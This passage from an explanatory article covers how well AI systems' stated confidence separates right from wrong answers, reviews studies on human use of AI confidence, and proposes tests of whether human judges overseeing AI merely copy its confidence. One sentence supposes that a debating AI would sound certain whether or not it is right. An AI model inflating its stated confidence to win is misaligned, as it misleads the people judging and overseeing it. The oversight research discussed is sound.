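accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and *r* is the switching point on the AI's confidence scale. The term in square brackets after *h* is the share of questions on which the AI's confidence falls below *r* and the person uses her own answer. The last term is the share on which the AI is right and confident enough for her to accept its answer.

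Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and named the most common colour. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. After each of the 100 animations, they learned the right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AI assistants, whose accuracy and AUROC2 they had set in advance. The last column applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice and isn't from the study.

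| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, but people did better the more clearly the assistant's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The assistant in the last row was right only 55% of the time, yet people did significantly better with it than with any of the first three. The formula predicts the results quite well, but it ignores variation in a person's own confidence, which an ideal user would also exploit, so participants fell a little short of what was possible.

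An AUROC2 of 0.99 is extreme, though. An assistant that is right 55% of the time and flags nearly all its errors is much like one that answers just over half the questions and leaves the rest to the person. It is therefore less surprising that this assistant beat a more accurate one whose errors were harder to spot.

The benefit also depends on what the person knows. Li and Steyvers point out that someone who can only guess should accept every answer, however unsure the AI is, so only the AI's accuracy matters. This limits the method's benefit in debates, which are meant for questions that judges know far less about than the AI. Questions with two possible answers are a partial exception, because a judge who knows that one answer is probably wrong also knows that the other is probably right.

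### Knowing how far to trust the AI's confidence

Participants in the dots experiment could learn whether the assistant was more confident when it was right, because they saw the correct answer every time. People who use AI at work seldom get such feedback, so an AI that reports 90% confidence looks the same to them whether its AUROC2 is 0.5 or 0.9. In *Metacognitive sensitivity* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Lee, Pruitt and colleagues argue that AI systems should therefore report their metacognitive sensitivity, to help people decide how far to trust them and when to follow their advice.

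Such a report would have to be specific to the task. Servajean and Servajean measured three language models released in 2025 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences for each. The table gives each model's M-ratio, with its AUROC2 in brackets:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
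| Spoken or written sentence | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1, so all three models could have made better use of their evidence. A user who knew only that Mistral's AUROC2 was 0.85 on the first task would trust its confidence far too much on the third.

AUROC2 is more useful than the M-ratio to someone who reads the AI's ratings, because the M-ratio adjusts for where a model sets its confidence criteria, and the user sees only the resulting ratings. Mistral had a respectable M-ratio of 0.69 on the third task, even though it used essentially two of the five confidence levels outside the first task.

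Mistral's d′ on the third task corresponds to an accuracy of about 73% if it has no bias. By Li and Steyvers' formula, a person who was also right 73% of the time could gain only about one percentage point in accuracy by using Mistral's confidence ratings to choose between its answers and her own. If Mistral had rated its confidence like an ideal observer with a fine-grained scale, its AUROC2 would have been about 0.69 and her gain about five points. Both estimates of her gain assume that her errors are unrelated to Mistral's.

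The assistants in the dots experiment had no stake in the outcome. In a debate, however, an AI trying to win would do best to sound certain whether or not it is right, so its stated confidence would be part of its argument.

### Better monitoring or borrowed confidence

If a judge's M-ratio rises after her team starts showing her an AI's confidence, she may have become better at noticing when her own reasons for a judgement are weak, or she may be repeating the AI's confidence rating as her own.

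A judge working alone might have a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.6, which gives an M-ratio of 0.6. She then gets an AI tool that labels outputs with 90% accuracy and states its confidence with an M-ratio of 0.9. If she copies both the label and the confidence, her d′ rises to 2.56, her meta-d′ to 2.30 and her M-ratio to 0.9. Her measured metacognition goes from poor to nearly ideal, but all of the improvement comes from the tool.

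This is harmless for some purposes, because the final ratings do pick out errors well. But a human judge is usually there to catch the errors the AI doesn't flag. If she repeats the AI's confidence, she will be sure of the same verdicts it is confidently wrong about, and nobody reading her ratings will know to recheck them.

To test directly whether a judge has learned to monitor her own judgement or is copying the AI's confidence, experimenters can hide the AI's confidence and measure her metacognitive sensitivity again on new outputs. Her confidence ratings will become much less informative if she was copying, but not if she has learned to monitor her judgement.

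If the AI's labels stay on the screen, the judge will probably keep adopting them, which alone lowered the M-ratio to about 0.65 in the earlier example of borrowed accuracy. She could therefore still have learned something even if her M-ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.65.

Researchers could avoid this by hiding the labels as well, or by adding a comparison group. With a comparison group, they would randomly assign judges to see either the AI's labels with its confidence or the labels alone, and later show everyone only the labels. Any effect of borrowed accuracy would be the same in both groups, so a higher meta-d′ among judges who had seen the AI's confidence would suggest that they had learned something from it. With 50 judges in each group and 100 verdicts per judge, the test would usually detect a difference in M-ratio of about 0.25 but would often miss a smaller one.

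Li and Steyvers' experiment may already contain part of the answer. They report how accurate participants became, but not whether their confidence became more informative. On each of the 100 trials, participants rated their confidence in a first answer before they saw the AI's answer, so the AI's confidence on that trial could not have influenced the rating. A researcher could check whether these first ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better in the last 50 trials than in the first 50, and whether any improvement was larger for people with a more sensitive assistant.

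With four possible answers, the analysis would have to use AUROC2 rather than meta-d′. That would be acceptable because the groups' accuracy before advice differed by only four points. Everyone also saw the right answers, which alone could have improved their monitoring, so only a difference between the groups would suggest that the AI's confidence was the cause. With about 22 people per group, the analysis could detect a difference between the groups of roughly 0.1 in how much AUROC2 changed.

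The revised ratings would show how much participants copied the assistant's confidence. If participants in the group whose assistant had an AUROC2 of 0.50 still raised and lowered their own ratings along with the assistant's, they were copying confidence ratings that were unrelated to whether the assistant was right.
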